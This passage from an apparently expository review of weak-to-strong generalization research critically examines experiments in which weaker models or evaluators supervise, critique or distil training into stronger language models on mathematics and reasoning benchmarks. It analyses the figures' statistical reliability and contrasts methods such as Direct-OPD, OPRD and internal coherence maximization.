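| MATH: Gemma-2b | 11.6% | 10.0% | 15.6% | 16.0% | 17.8% | −26% | 71% |
| MATH: Mistral-7b | 13.6% | 14.4% | 14.8% | 17.0% | 17.8% | 19% | 81% |

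On MATH, the student trained on all of Gemma-2b's solutions solved 50 of the 500 test problems, while Gemma-2b solved 58. Yang and colleagues conclude that naive fine-tuning is inadequate for hard reasoning. The result is good evidence that naive fine-tuning failed to help, but not that it did harm, because with so few problems the difference is well within sampling error. Gemma-2b is also only 31 problems below the ceiling, which makes every PGR in that row imprecise.

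Agreement was also a poorer filter on these harder problems. Gemma-2b and the student agreed on only 448 of 6,000 problems, too few for good training, so the researchers added random problems on which the models disagreed to bring the total to 1,000. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, only 46% of the agreed answers were correct, though this was far above the supervisor's accuracy. DPO on pairs from such data lowered the student's accuracy with all three supervisors, while ORPO raised it by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems. In *Iterative Label Refinement*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt also found that DPO lowered mathematical accuracy when the comparisons were unreliable.

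Yang and colleagues designed their last experiment to be closer to the future problem. They used the newer Llama 3 models, and the 8-billion-parameter version, already trained as an assistant, supervised the 70-billion-parameter one. On GSM8K and MATH, prompting brought out most of the large model's ability, and training either added little or made it worse. They therefore switched to OlympicArena, a very difficult set of problems from several disciplines, released after the models. Naive fine-tuning scored 12.46%, and the full two-stage method scored 15.65%.

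That gain amounts to 10 problems, because the test has 313 and the scores correspond to 39 and 49 correct answers. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.125 × 0.875 / 313 + 0.157 × 0.843 / 313) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. The 3.2-point gain is only slightly larger than one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +9 points. Both students answered the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison could be more precise. It would still reach the usual threshold for significance only if one student was right and the other wrong on no more than about 25 problems. PGR is not available here because the training problems came without solutions, so the researchers could not train a ceiling model. The experiment is a reasonable demonstration that the method can run without correct solutions, but it is weak evidence that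 the method works on problems this hard.

### Easier training problems and low ceilings

Filtering also tends to keep the easier problems, which had held students back in OpenAI's chess experiments. Shi and colleagues measured the same effect in mathematics with a filter that needs only the supervisor. The supervisor solves each problem 10 times, and they keep the problem if the most common answer appears often enough.

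As the threshold rose, a larger share of the remaining answers was correct, but the average difficulty of the MATH problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Some topics also became much rarer. Counting and probability, for example, fell from 10.8% of the problems to 4.3%. The student's accuracy rose and then declined as the threshold increased.

To remedy this, the researchers give the student the discarded problems after its first round of training, when it is better than its supervisor. The student solves each problem repeatedly, and the researchers keep the answers it gives most consistently. They then train a fresh copy of the student on the old and new solutions together.

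| Supervisor → student | Naive | Filtered | With recovered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: Llama 3 8B → 70B | 75.2% (PGR 7%) | 80.3% (99%) | 81.5% (121%) |
| GSM8K: DeepSeek 7B → 67B | 62.4% (51%) | 71.1% (83%) | 72.9% (90%) |
| MATH: DeepSeek 7B → 67B | 16.8% (66%) | 21.2% (120%) | 21.8% (127%) |

Most of the improvement came from the first filter. Recovering the hard problems added between 0.6 and 1.8 points, and it helped only because Shi and colleagues also filtered the student's new answers. On GSM8K with Llama 3, adding all the new answers unfiltered left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. The table gives the result for the best of several thresholds, and picking the best makes slight use of the correct answers. In the Llama 3 experiment, the choice of threshold made little difference, since all four gave between 80.7% and 81.5%.

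A PGR above 100% means that the student outscored a model trained on correct solutions. For the Llama 3 student, this is partly noise, because it beat its implied ceiling of 80.4% by about 15 problems out of 1,319, which is less than one standard error. But the ceiling may also be too low, because the ceiling model trains on whichever correct solution the dataset contains, and it might learn more from others. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reports that several studies have found that models trained on model-written solutions outperform models trained on human-written ones. If so, the PGRs in Yang and colleagues' experiment are probably too high as well. A fairer ceiling would use correct solutions in the student's own style. However, when Yang and colleagues trained Llama2-70b on its own prompted solutions with correct answers, it scored 63.9% to 66.6%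 on GSM8K, lower than the ceiling from human-written solutions, so the size and direction of the bias may depend on the model.

### Supervisors already trained to reason

The 94% figure comes from *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). The supervisors were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Another project had already trained them to write long, step-by-step solutions through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them when their final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that had not had this training. They learned by ordinary fine-tuning on the supervisor's solutions to the harder MATH problems.

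The ceiling is also different. Instead of a student fine-tuned on correct solutions, Yuan and colleagues used a version of the same student that the project behind the supervisors had trained directly by reinforcement learning with correct answers. They call their measure "reasoning gap recovered", but apart from the new ceiling it is the same formula as PGR. This is a more demanding standard, since reinforcement learning was the best method they knew for the purpose. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter student, a version of Qwen2.5 specialized for mathematics, on 500 MATH problems:

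| | 0.5B supervisor | 1.5B supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's score | 32.2% | 59.0% |
| Student before training | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Student trained on all weak solutions | 52.0% | 71.2% |
| Student trained on weak solutions with correct answers | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| Student trained by reinforcement learning (ceiling) | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Gap recovered, all solutions | 41% | 58% |
| Gap recovered, correct answers only | 77% | 94% |

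The 94% recovery therefore depends on removing every weak-model solution with a wrong final answer, which requires knowing the correct answer to each training problem. Using those answers is cheating in OpenAI's terms. Without the filter, recovery was 58%, which is the figure to compare with other weak-to-strong results.

The supervisor may also have passed correct answers on to the student, as may have happened with the image classifiers in *Vision Superalignment*. Yuan and colleagues followed SimpleRL-Zoo, the project that supplied the supervisors, in choosing training problems, and they don't mention separating the supervisors' problems from the students'. The supervisors had probably already been rewarded in training for solving many of the problems they later solved for the students.

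Training on all of the half-billion-parameter supervisor's solutions lowered the student's accuracy from 60.2% to 52.0%. The PGR was still 41%, because it is measured from the supervisor's score rather than the student's accuracy before training. In reasoning, PGR can therefore be positive even when supervision made the student worse.

The formula fails more badly when a supervisor scores above the ceiling. On a competition test of 40 problems, a 7-billion-parameter supervisor scored 65.0%, while its 14-billion-parameter student scored 60.0% after reinforcement learning, which is the ceiling. The student trained on all the weak solutions scored 57.5%, lower than both, but its published recovery is 150%, since (57.5 − 65.0) / (60.0 − 65.0) is 1.5. The student trained only on solutions with correct answers did better, scoring 62.5%, but its recovery is only 50%. Yuan and colleagues average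 these ratios with those from other tests, so the raw scores are more reliable than the averages.

Judging by the raw scores, the 7-billion-parameter supervisor was arguably not the weaker model in its pair. It averaged 50.5% over five tests, compared with 35.9% for the untrained 14-billion-parameter student. When trained on all of the supervisor's solutions, the student reached about 50%, matching its supervisor but not surpassing it. The pair with the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor is a much better example of weak-to-strong generalization, because both models started at about 31% and the student rose to 45.6% without the filter.

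### Training on wrong solutions

Yuan and colleagues also trained students only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The averages over the five tests were:

| Supervisor → student | Before training | All solutions | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B → 7B | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| 7B → 14B | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| 14B → 32B | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

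Students that never saw a solution with a correct answer improved by 13 to 17 points. Yuan and colleagues write that wrong solutions worked better than the unfiltered set for the smallest student, but their averages show the opposite. Wrong solutions did better only for the middle pair, by 0.3 points. This discrepancy does not affect the main finding, because wrong solutions gave most of the benefit of unfiltered ones in every case.

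One example shows how a wrong solution can still be useful. The problem asks for the last digit of a count, and the supervisor correctly reduced the count to the sum 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰. It then gave the last digit of 5¹⁰ as 0 instead of 5, which made its final answer 0 instead of 5. The solution still gives a student a good approach to learn from, with one arithmetic error. The untrained student took a wrong approach and wrote a short computer program instead of an argument. A student trained on the supervisor's solutions solved the problem correctly, with an answer about as long as the supervisor's.

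The student seems to learn mainly to reason at length. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 71.2% on the MATH test after learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, but only 67.2% after learning from a 32-billion-parameter model that had not had reinforcement learning. Yet the larger model scored higher than the supervisor on the 40-problem competition test, 42.5% against 27.5%. The student's answers on that test also grew from an average of 883 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,546, a larger increase than after reinforcement learning.

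Some of the improvement may come simply from the student learning to give answers in a form the test could read. Before training, it scored 14.1% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions where guessing would give about 25%. A score so far below chance suggests that its answers were often unreadable to the test, and any consistent set of worked examples might fix that. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, putting four examples in the prompt tripled the student's accuracy. Yuan and colleagues report no comparable prompt for their student.

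These results are strong evidence for elicitation, since solutions with wrong answers can hardly have taught the students which answers are right. They are less encouraging about oversight, because they suggest that the students learned a way of working from their supervisors and otherwise relied on their own knowledge. This is harmless when the student's knowledge is correct and the task is to find a number. But when supervision is meant to convey what people want, a student that learns only the form of the weak labels, and not their content, does not learn what people want.

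### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Filtering solutions by their final answers leaves in those that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and Bansal and colleagues tested how much harm these do. They trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on solutions by the 9-billion-parameter version that had correct final answers, and compared this with training it on its own solutions, filtered the same way. Both models had the same amount of computing to generate solutions, which allowed the smaller one three attempts per problem for each attempt by the larger.

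On MATH, the student did better with the weak model's solutions, by a relative 5.8% with few attempts per problem and 4.3% with many. The extra attempts solved more of the problems and produced more varied solutions. Bansal and colleagues read 50 solutions from each model and found faulty reasoning more often in the weak model's, by 7 percentage points on MATH and 2 on GSM8K. But according to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged the students' solutions after training, students trained on the weak model's data reached right answers by faulty reasoning no more often than the others did.

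The advantage disappeared when the researchers stopped using correct answers to filter the solutions. More than 65% of both Gemma models' unfiltered solutions had wrong final answers, and the student did slightly better when trained on its own solutions than on the weak model's. This was still true when a language model judged which solutions to keep, which reduced the share of wrong answers to about 25%. In a parallel experiment with two Gemini models, the cheaper model's solutions remained the better training data even without correct answers. However, the students there were Gemma models learning from Gemini, so that result compares two teachers and doesn't show a weak model supervising a stronger one.

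## Reinforcement learning for reasoning with help from weaker models

In reinforcement learning, a student writes its own solutions instead of copying a supervisor's, so it does not have to take on a weaker model's style and mistakes. A weaker model can still help by judging or criticizing those solutions, or by going through reinforcement learning first and passing on what it learned. Researchers study weak judges and critics mostly as a way to oversee models that people cannot reliably check. They pass on a small model's learning mostly to reduce the computing needed for training, and the small model has usually learned from correct answers.

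### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers a program can check. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) uses a common version called GRPO. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

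If all eight solutions are wrong, as often happens, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. *POPE* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved fewer than half the problems in a widely used training set, even with 32 attempts at each.

### Evaluators trained on easier problems

On problems beyond human ability, nobody has the correct answers to check against. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether supervision on easier problems can make up for the missing answers. They split the MATH problems by difficulty. The models could learn from questions, worked solutions and answers at levels 1 to 3, but only from the questions at levels 4 and 5.

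Sun and colleagues have reliable labels for problems up to level 3 and none for harder ones, which is a different problem from the noisy labels of the 2023 experiment. Their approach depends on whether an evaluator that learned from easy problems can still tell good solutions from bad ones on hard problems. This resembles a future in which people can supervise simple tasks well but can't supervise the hardest tasks at all.

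The evaluators were reward models. Some judged whether each step of a solution was correct, some judged the final answer, and some did both. Sun and colleagues first used them to choose among many solutions by weighted voting, which adds up the evaluator's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions end in 12 and score 0.2 each, and two end in 15 and score 0.7 each, the totals are 0.6 and 1.4, so weighted voting picks 15 where a simple majority vote would pick 12.

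A 34-billion-parameter solver reached 52.5% on a 500-problem test covering all five levels, using 1,024 solutions per problem and an evaluator trained on easy problems. Majority voting over 256 solutions gave 43.4% or 46.0%, depending on the training data. The evaluator's advantage was larger on the harder problems. In most comparisons the evaluator and solver were the same size, but a 7-billion-parameter evaluator also improved the 34-billion-parameter solver, a setup closer to weak-to-strong supervision. In programming, an evaluator trained on introductory problems raised a 34-billion-parameter model's success on interview-level problems from 3.3% with one program to 10.7% by choosing the best of 16.

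The researchers then trained 7-billion-parameter solvers by reinforcement learning, with the evaluator scoring their solutions to the hard problems. The results with the better of two sets of training solutions were:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, easy problems only | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Supervised, all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on easy problems, checking final answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
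| Reinforcement learning on all problems, with the evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that the last solver outscored models trained on hard answers without ever training on them itself, but nearly all of its improvement was on easy problems. The percentages imply 238 easy and 262 hard test problems, so the solver got 23 more easy problems right than the model given supervised training on easy problems, and only 3 more hard ones. With the other set of training solutions, it got 7 more hard problems right. When the researchers used DPO instead, adding the hard problems lowered accuracy on them from 16.0% to 10.7%. *POPE* describes a similar pattern: training on a mixture of easy and hard problems speeds up progress on the easy ones and often stalls it on the hard ones.

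Supervised training on hard solutions didn't help on the hard problems either, so the solvers may have been too weak for any kind of supervision to help much. The study therefore gives good evidence that an evaluator can rank solutions to problems harder than those it learned from, but little evidence that training a solver on the evaluator's scores makes the solver better at such problems.

The researchers chose when to stop reinforcement learning by checking accuracy on 500 other problems from all five levels, so some information about hard answers still influenced training. The step from level 3 to level 5 is also modest, since both contain competition problems with a single correct answer. In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues still listed generalization from easier training tasks as an open problem for work that lacks clear criteria.

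### Weak models as critics

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer method that requires less of the weak model. The weak model comments on a strong model's answer, for example by pointing out a missing condition, and the strong model then revises it. The weak model doesn't need to know the answer or decide whether the strong model is right.

With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions, it improved only from 50.5% to 52.0%, or by about three questions. The gains look larger when the model gets 16 attempts and needs only one correct answer, but random guessing would succeed on 99% of four-option questions under that rule, so a higher score may only reflect more varied answers.

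It is unclear how much the critic's comments matter, because the study doesn't test the strong model revising without them. On IFEval with 16 attempts, the score rose from 77.8% to 90.8% with ordinary critiques, and to 88.0% with critiques chosen, where possible, because they had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The chance to revise seems to explain most of the gain on that test. On GPQA-Diamond, critiques chosen the same way gave no improvement, so their content did matter there.

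Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer as it would after reading a useful critique, but without seeing one. On 121 held-out science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best point in training, then fell to 39.3% by the end. The method is meant for cases where reliable labels don't exist, but as tested it needs them, because a critique was kept for training only if the revised answer was correct.

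### A small model's change as a reward

Suppose reinforcement learning has greatly improved a small model, and developers want the same improvement in a larger one. Training the larger model to imitate the small one can make it worse, because the small model's behavior reflects its limited ability as well as what it learned. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, pass on only the change. The large student writes a solution, and two copies of the small model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, compute how likely they would have been to write each token. The token's reward is

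r = log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

For example, suppose the student has just finished a calculation and is about to write either "However", which would start a check, or "Therefore", which would introduce the answer.

| Next token | Small model before | Small model after | Reward | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "However" | 2% | 6% | log(6/2) = +1.10 | 30% |
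| "Therefore" | 50% | 40% | log(40/50) = −0.22 | 60% |

Imitating the trained small model would lower the student's probability of writing "However" from 30% toward 6%, but the reward raises it, because training made the small model three times as likely to write that word. The small model's strong preference for "Therefore" mostly cancels out because the model already had it before training.

A penalty keeps the student from moving too far from its starting point. If α is the strength of the penalty, the ideal new probability of each token is proportional to

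student's starting probability × (small model's probability after / before)^(1/α)

With α = 1, "However" gets 0.30 × 3 = 0.90 and "Therefore" gets 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48. The student gives all other tokens together 10%, and their share in the small model rose from 48% to 54%, so they get 0.10 × 54/48 ≈ 0.11. Dividing by the total gives "However" a probability of about 60% and "Therefore" about 32%. The method gives each token credit only for its own reward, so "However" gets no credit for starting a check that later turns out to be useful.

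The justification comes from a known result about reinforcement learning with this kind of penalty. If the small model's training maximized a reward R with penalty strength β, its final probability for a whole solution is proportional to its initial probability times exp(R/β). Taking logarithms gives

log(probability after) − log(probability before) = R/β − a constant for that problem

If training reached the theoretical optimum, the difference between the two models would therefore rank solutions exactly as the original reward did. Real training stops earlier, so the ranking is only approximate. DPO uses the same identity to train a model on preferences, while Feng and colleagues use it to recover a reward from a trained model. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), a follow-up, uses the same token reward without assuming that the small model reached the optimum.

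### Direct On-Policy Distillation

Feng and colleagues call their method Direct On-Policy Distillation, or Direct-OPD. ("On-policy" means that the student trains on solutions it writes itself.) Their main small model had 1.5 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 28.5% to 51.3%. They passed the change on to three students:

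| Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |

Qwen3-1.7B's gain is the best-known result, but this student was barely larger than the small model and started out slightly less accurate. The other two students provide stronger evidence, because they were already more accurate than the trained small model and still improved. Plain imitation lowered R1-Distill-7B's accuracy to about 50%. Each test has only 30 problems, so Qwen3-4B's gain on AIME 2024 is about 1.5 more correct answers per attempt.

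The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about 4 hours on eight A100 chips. Feng and colleagues compare this with at least a week on 32 chips for a project that reached a similar score by training the same model directly. The 4 hours don't include training the small model, which is reasonable if that model already exists or will be used for many students. They also ran a more complete comparison, in which 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 chips for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 320 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one. If both runs used the same number of chips, training the small model and transferring the change takes about half as much compute as training the large one directly. The transfer also gave higher accuracy for the same number of reinforcement learning steps.

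Nobody checks the student's answers during the transfer, so the reward is only as good as the small model's scoring of text it didn't write. Feng and colleagues found that a higher reward did not reliably mean higher accuracy. If the student drifts toward text that both copies of the small model rate as very unlikely, the difference between their ratings can be large but meaningless. The researchers therefore trained on only the first 2,000 tokens of each solution. Training on the first 6,000 moved the student further in the direction of the small model's change, but average accuracy was 45.6%, compared with 48.8% at 2,000. They could detect the problem because they had correct answers to test against. In Afzali and colleagues' experiments, a weak reward model likewise became unreliable once the student started writing new responses.

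### Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference to build an imaginary teacher for the student to imitate. The method adds the small model's change to the student's original scores for each possible next token, then converts the sums into probabilities. In the example above, this teacher would give "However" the same 60%. Most of the teacher's behavior comes from the student's starting model, so imitating the teacher doesn't pull the student down toward the small model's level.

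The student was Qwen3-8B, and the small expert was a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming.

| | Mathematics, four tests | GPQA-Diamond | Programming, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 17.0% | 38.9% | 57.6% |
| Small expert | 48.8% | 51.8% | 61.5% |
| Student imitating the expert directly | 46.5% | 54.4% | 58.7% |
| Student imitating the constructed teacher | 51.8% | 56.5% | 60.9% |

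Training on mathematics alone raised the student's score on GPQA-Diamond from 38.9% to 56.5%, so what the student learned carried over to science questions. But direct imitation also took the student past the expert on this test, and the constructed teacher beat imitation by 2.1 points, or about four of 198 questions. The mathematics tests are better evidence for the constructed teacher, since only it brought the student above the expert there, though neither method did so in programming.

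Qwen3-8B's starting score was low at least partly because Yu and colleagues turned off its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Training raised its average on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems from 23.6% to 64.5%. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the same model scored 71.7% on those problems with thinking turned on and no further training. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from bringing out a way of reasoning that the model already had.

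Yu and colleagues also tried pairs of models that needed no new reinforcement learning. One pair consisted of ordinary Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Transferring the difference between them raised the student's mathematics average from 17.0% to 23.0%, although both models were weaker than the student. Of the results here, this comes closest to improvement from weak models alone, because the method used no correct answers to create or transfer the difference. The signal isn't purely weak, however, because Qwen's developers trained the smaller models in this series partly on the outputs of much larger ones. Another pair used one small model, given a correct hint and then a wrong one. This raised the average by only 1.4 points, and writing the hints requires a reference solution.

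### On-Policy Reverse Distillation

Both methods limit the student to whatever improvement the small model found. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) introduces OPRD, which avoids this limit by training the student with its own verifiable rewards and using the small model only to speed up learning.

At each token, ordinary reinforcement learning proposes an update to the student's scores. OPRD compares this update with the direction in which the small model's scores changed during its own training. It enlarges the part of the update that lies along that direction and leaves the rest alone:

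new update = g + λ · (d · g) · d

where g is the student's update, d is the small model's direction scaled to length 1, and λ is normally 0.5. Suppose g is 3 units along d and 4 units in other directions. OPRD changes the 3 to 4.5 and keeps the 4. If g is 3 units against d, OPRD makes it 4.5 units against d, so the student moves away from the small model faster when the checked answers support that. If g is zero, it stays zero, which means that the small model can never push the student anywhere on its own.

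Park and colleagues compared the methods using small models with 4 billion parameters and students with 8 billion. The tests were AIME 2024, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and string manipulation tasks.

| | AIME 2024 | Logic puzzles | Strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 42.5% | 57.5% | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Student before training | 25.6% | 11.0% | 3.0% | 13.2% |
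| Reinforcement learning alone | 46.6% | 54.2% | 35.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct imitation | 46.9% | 55.0% | 35.1% | 45.7% |
| Supervised training on correct weak solutions | 45.4% | 62.5% | 38.0% | 48.6% |
| Direct-OPD | 35.0% | 49.2% | 29.2% | 37.8% |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 53.0% | 59.5% | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| OPRD | 66.9% | 73.3% | 42.2% | 60.8% |

The scores for trained students are averages over five points during training, so they favor methods that learn quickly and don't measure final performance. In the learning curves, OPRD reached the small model's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than reinforcement learning alone. In one run, a small model that solved only 29% of the logic puzzles helped a student reach about 88%.

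Direct-OPD did worse than imitation here, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that the students started at different levels relative to the small models. Feng and colleagues' student, R1-Distill-7B, was already better than the small model, so imitation held it back, whereas Park and colleagues' students started far below their small models and had a lot to gain from copying them. Park and colleagues also used Direct-OPD's published settings instead of tuning them for these models, although Feng and colleagues had warned that the best settings differ between pairs of models.

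OPRD can fail because the small model's change includes more than better reasoning. On a puzzle about colored cubes, reinforcement learning had made the small model's responses much shorter. OPRD transferred this change to the student, whose responses shrank until its accuracy stalled at 52.5%. Measuring the change from a later point in training, after most of the shortening had happened, raised the student's accuracy to 89.5%. Subtracting the earlier model removes its old behaviors but keeps all the behaviors that training added, including those that don't help.

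The method also can't help when the student gets every answer wrong, because there is no update to enlarge. In a test with a much weaker student, OPRD stayed below 20% on the logic puzzles, while plain imitation reached 40.5%. *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026) uses a weak model earlier in the process to suggest short continuations for the stronger model to finish. Checked answers then determine whether the stronger model should learn to write those continuations itself.

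### Guiding a frozen model

All of these transfers change the student's weights. *Allspark* (Liang et al.) instead trains a small model to help another model reason. During training, the small model takes turns reasoning with a frozen copy of its original version and earns a reward when the copy's final answer is correct. After training, a stronger frozen model replaces the copy. The two models can come from different developers because they exchange only text. The stronger model writes the final answer, so it can ignore the small model's bad suggestions.

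On 96 ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, the large model Inkling scored 78.1% alone at its best setting and 81.6% with a smaller partner from the same family. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B, the partner made almost no difference, with one fewer correct answer out of 128 in mathematics and two more in reasoning. Partners without this training made the stronger model worse.

### From oversight to cheaper training

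The methods differ in how they use correct answers:

| Method | Preparing the weak model or evaluator | Training the student |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard evaluators | Answers to easy problems | Answers to easy problems; hard ones only for choosing when to stop |
| Weak critics (science questions) | None | Answers select the critiques |
| Direct-OPD | Answers reward the small model | None |
| Yu and colleagues, trained expert | Answers reward the small model | None |
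| Yu and colleagues, two model sizes | None added | None |
| OPRD | Answers reward the small model | Answers reward the student |
| Allspark | Answers reward the small model | No training |

The researchers' stated aims match this division. Sun and colleagues want to improve models on tasks that people can't supervise, and Jin and colleagues present their critics as a form of oversight. Feng and colleagues are motivated by the expense of repeating reinforcement learning on every new large model. Yu and colleagues want to cheaply improve the strongest models when no stronger teacher exists. Park and colleagues want each generation of models to speed up the training of the next, and Liang and colleagues want to let researchers with modest budgets test training methods on small models.

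These aims are useful, but they address a different question from the one posed in 2023. OpenAI's small model stood in for people whose judgments are often wrong. The small models in Direct-OPD and OPRD learned from a program that checks answers reliably, so they are weak only in ability. Their success shows that a large model can benefit from a small model's good training, but it is little evidence about whether a large model can overcome bad supervision. OPRD doesn't test this at all, because its student also has the correct answers.

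The same methods could test it if the small model's rewards came from an unreliable judge. The theory suggests a poor outcome, because the difference between the two copies of the small model would reproduce the judge's ranking of solutions, including its mistakes. The shortened responses in the cube puzzles show that an unhelpful habit can pass to a larger model in this way. The student's pretraining might offer some protection. When Rahman and colleagues deliberately corrupted the answers used for rewards, Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science, which their pretraining had covered well. Llama models in mathematics and Qwen models on graph problems did clearly worse once half or more of the training problems had wrong answers. But none of the transfer studies trained its small model on corrupted answers or an unreliable judge's verdicts.

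## Controls that remove or replace the weak supervisor

PGR compares a student with its supervisor and with a ceiling, but not with the same student without a supervisor. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, its student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 75%. If the student scores 74% with a good prompt and no training on the weak labels, those labels added only one point, a sixth of the gap between 74% and 80%. The high PGR would show that the ability was easy to elicit, but would be little evidence about the supervisor. The same is true if the student does as well after training on its own answers or on random feedback.

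### Prompting in the 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues tried the simplest control, prompting models without any fine-tuning, on seven language tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and ethics. The prompt contained either an instruction alone (zero-shot) or an instruction with five correctly labeled examples (five-shot). Most models did poorly, but the largest did far better. On many of the tasks, their five-shot results were competitive with fine-tuning on correct labels.

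Accuracy was lower when the five examples in the prompt had weak labels instead of correct ones, and it rose with the quality of the supervisor, so the labels mattered. But for the largest students, prompting with five weakly labeled examples worked about as well as naive fine-tuning on the whole weakly labeled set, or better. Only fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally beat prompting. The experiment didn't test prompts with random labels, so it didn't measure how much the examples helped just by clarifying the task and format.

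Burns and colleagues suspected that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning, because prompts should work best on tasks that resemble pretraining text. If so, prompting would be less competitive with weak supervision for abilities that no human text demonstrates. They did not test this, although prompting was impossible in their image experiment because the DINO networks had never learned category names.

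Chess was a harder test for the supervisor because the zero-shot baseline was strong. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so a model could often find a good move by continuing the game. This helps explain why some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. In mathematics, too, Llama 2 without fine-tuning scored 56.48% on GSM8K when prompted with four weak solutions, far above naive fine-tuning.

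### Training on the model's own labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* removes the supervisor altogether. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a set is

U = α · Σ log P(label of item i | item i and all the other labeled items) − number of contradictions

where P is the model's probability and α is a weight, normally 50. The first term alone could favor giving every item the same label. The second term discourages this by counting simple contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem both being "true".

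Consider the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse can't both be true. If the model sees the claim about honesty labeled "true", it will expect the claim about correct code to be true as well, so labels that follow the idea of harmlessness get a high score. The search works as follows:

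1. Give eight items random labels.
2. Pick an item and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the other labels.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

The search can revisit an item to correct early mistakes. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels and compared them with copies trained on other labels.

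| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better chat response | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

The reference labels are correct answers, except for the chat responses. There, each label is one person's judgment, and the test uses the majority view of four people. On the blog posts, people were right about 60% of the time. If we treat those people as weak supervisors, the PGR is (79.7 − 60) / (80.5 − 60), or 96%, although the model used none of their labels.

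One possible explanation is that Llama models tolerate wrong labels well. To test this, the researchers randomly corrupted correct labels until their accuracy exactly matched that of ICM's labels. Models given the corrupted labels as examples in a prompt did substantially worse. Random errors were also more harmful than a model's own errors in Tao and Li's preference experiment, so a control with matched accuracy is useful whenever a study attributes its results to the quality of its labels.

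Zero-shot prompting would have been a misleading control because, even with a heavily optimized prompt, the pretrained models scored about 48% on the mathematics solutions and 50% on the chat responses, roughly chance. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, therefore tested simpler alternatives to ICM, including prompts whose examples had random labels. According to Canavan and colleagues, one alternative, which repeatedly feeds the model's predictions back into its prompt as examples, produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

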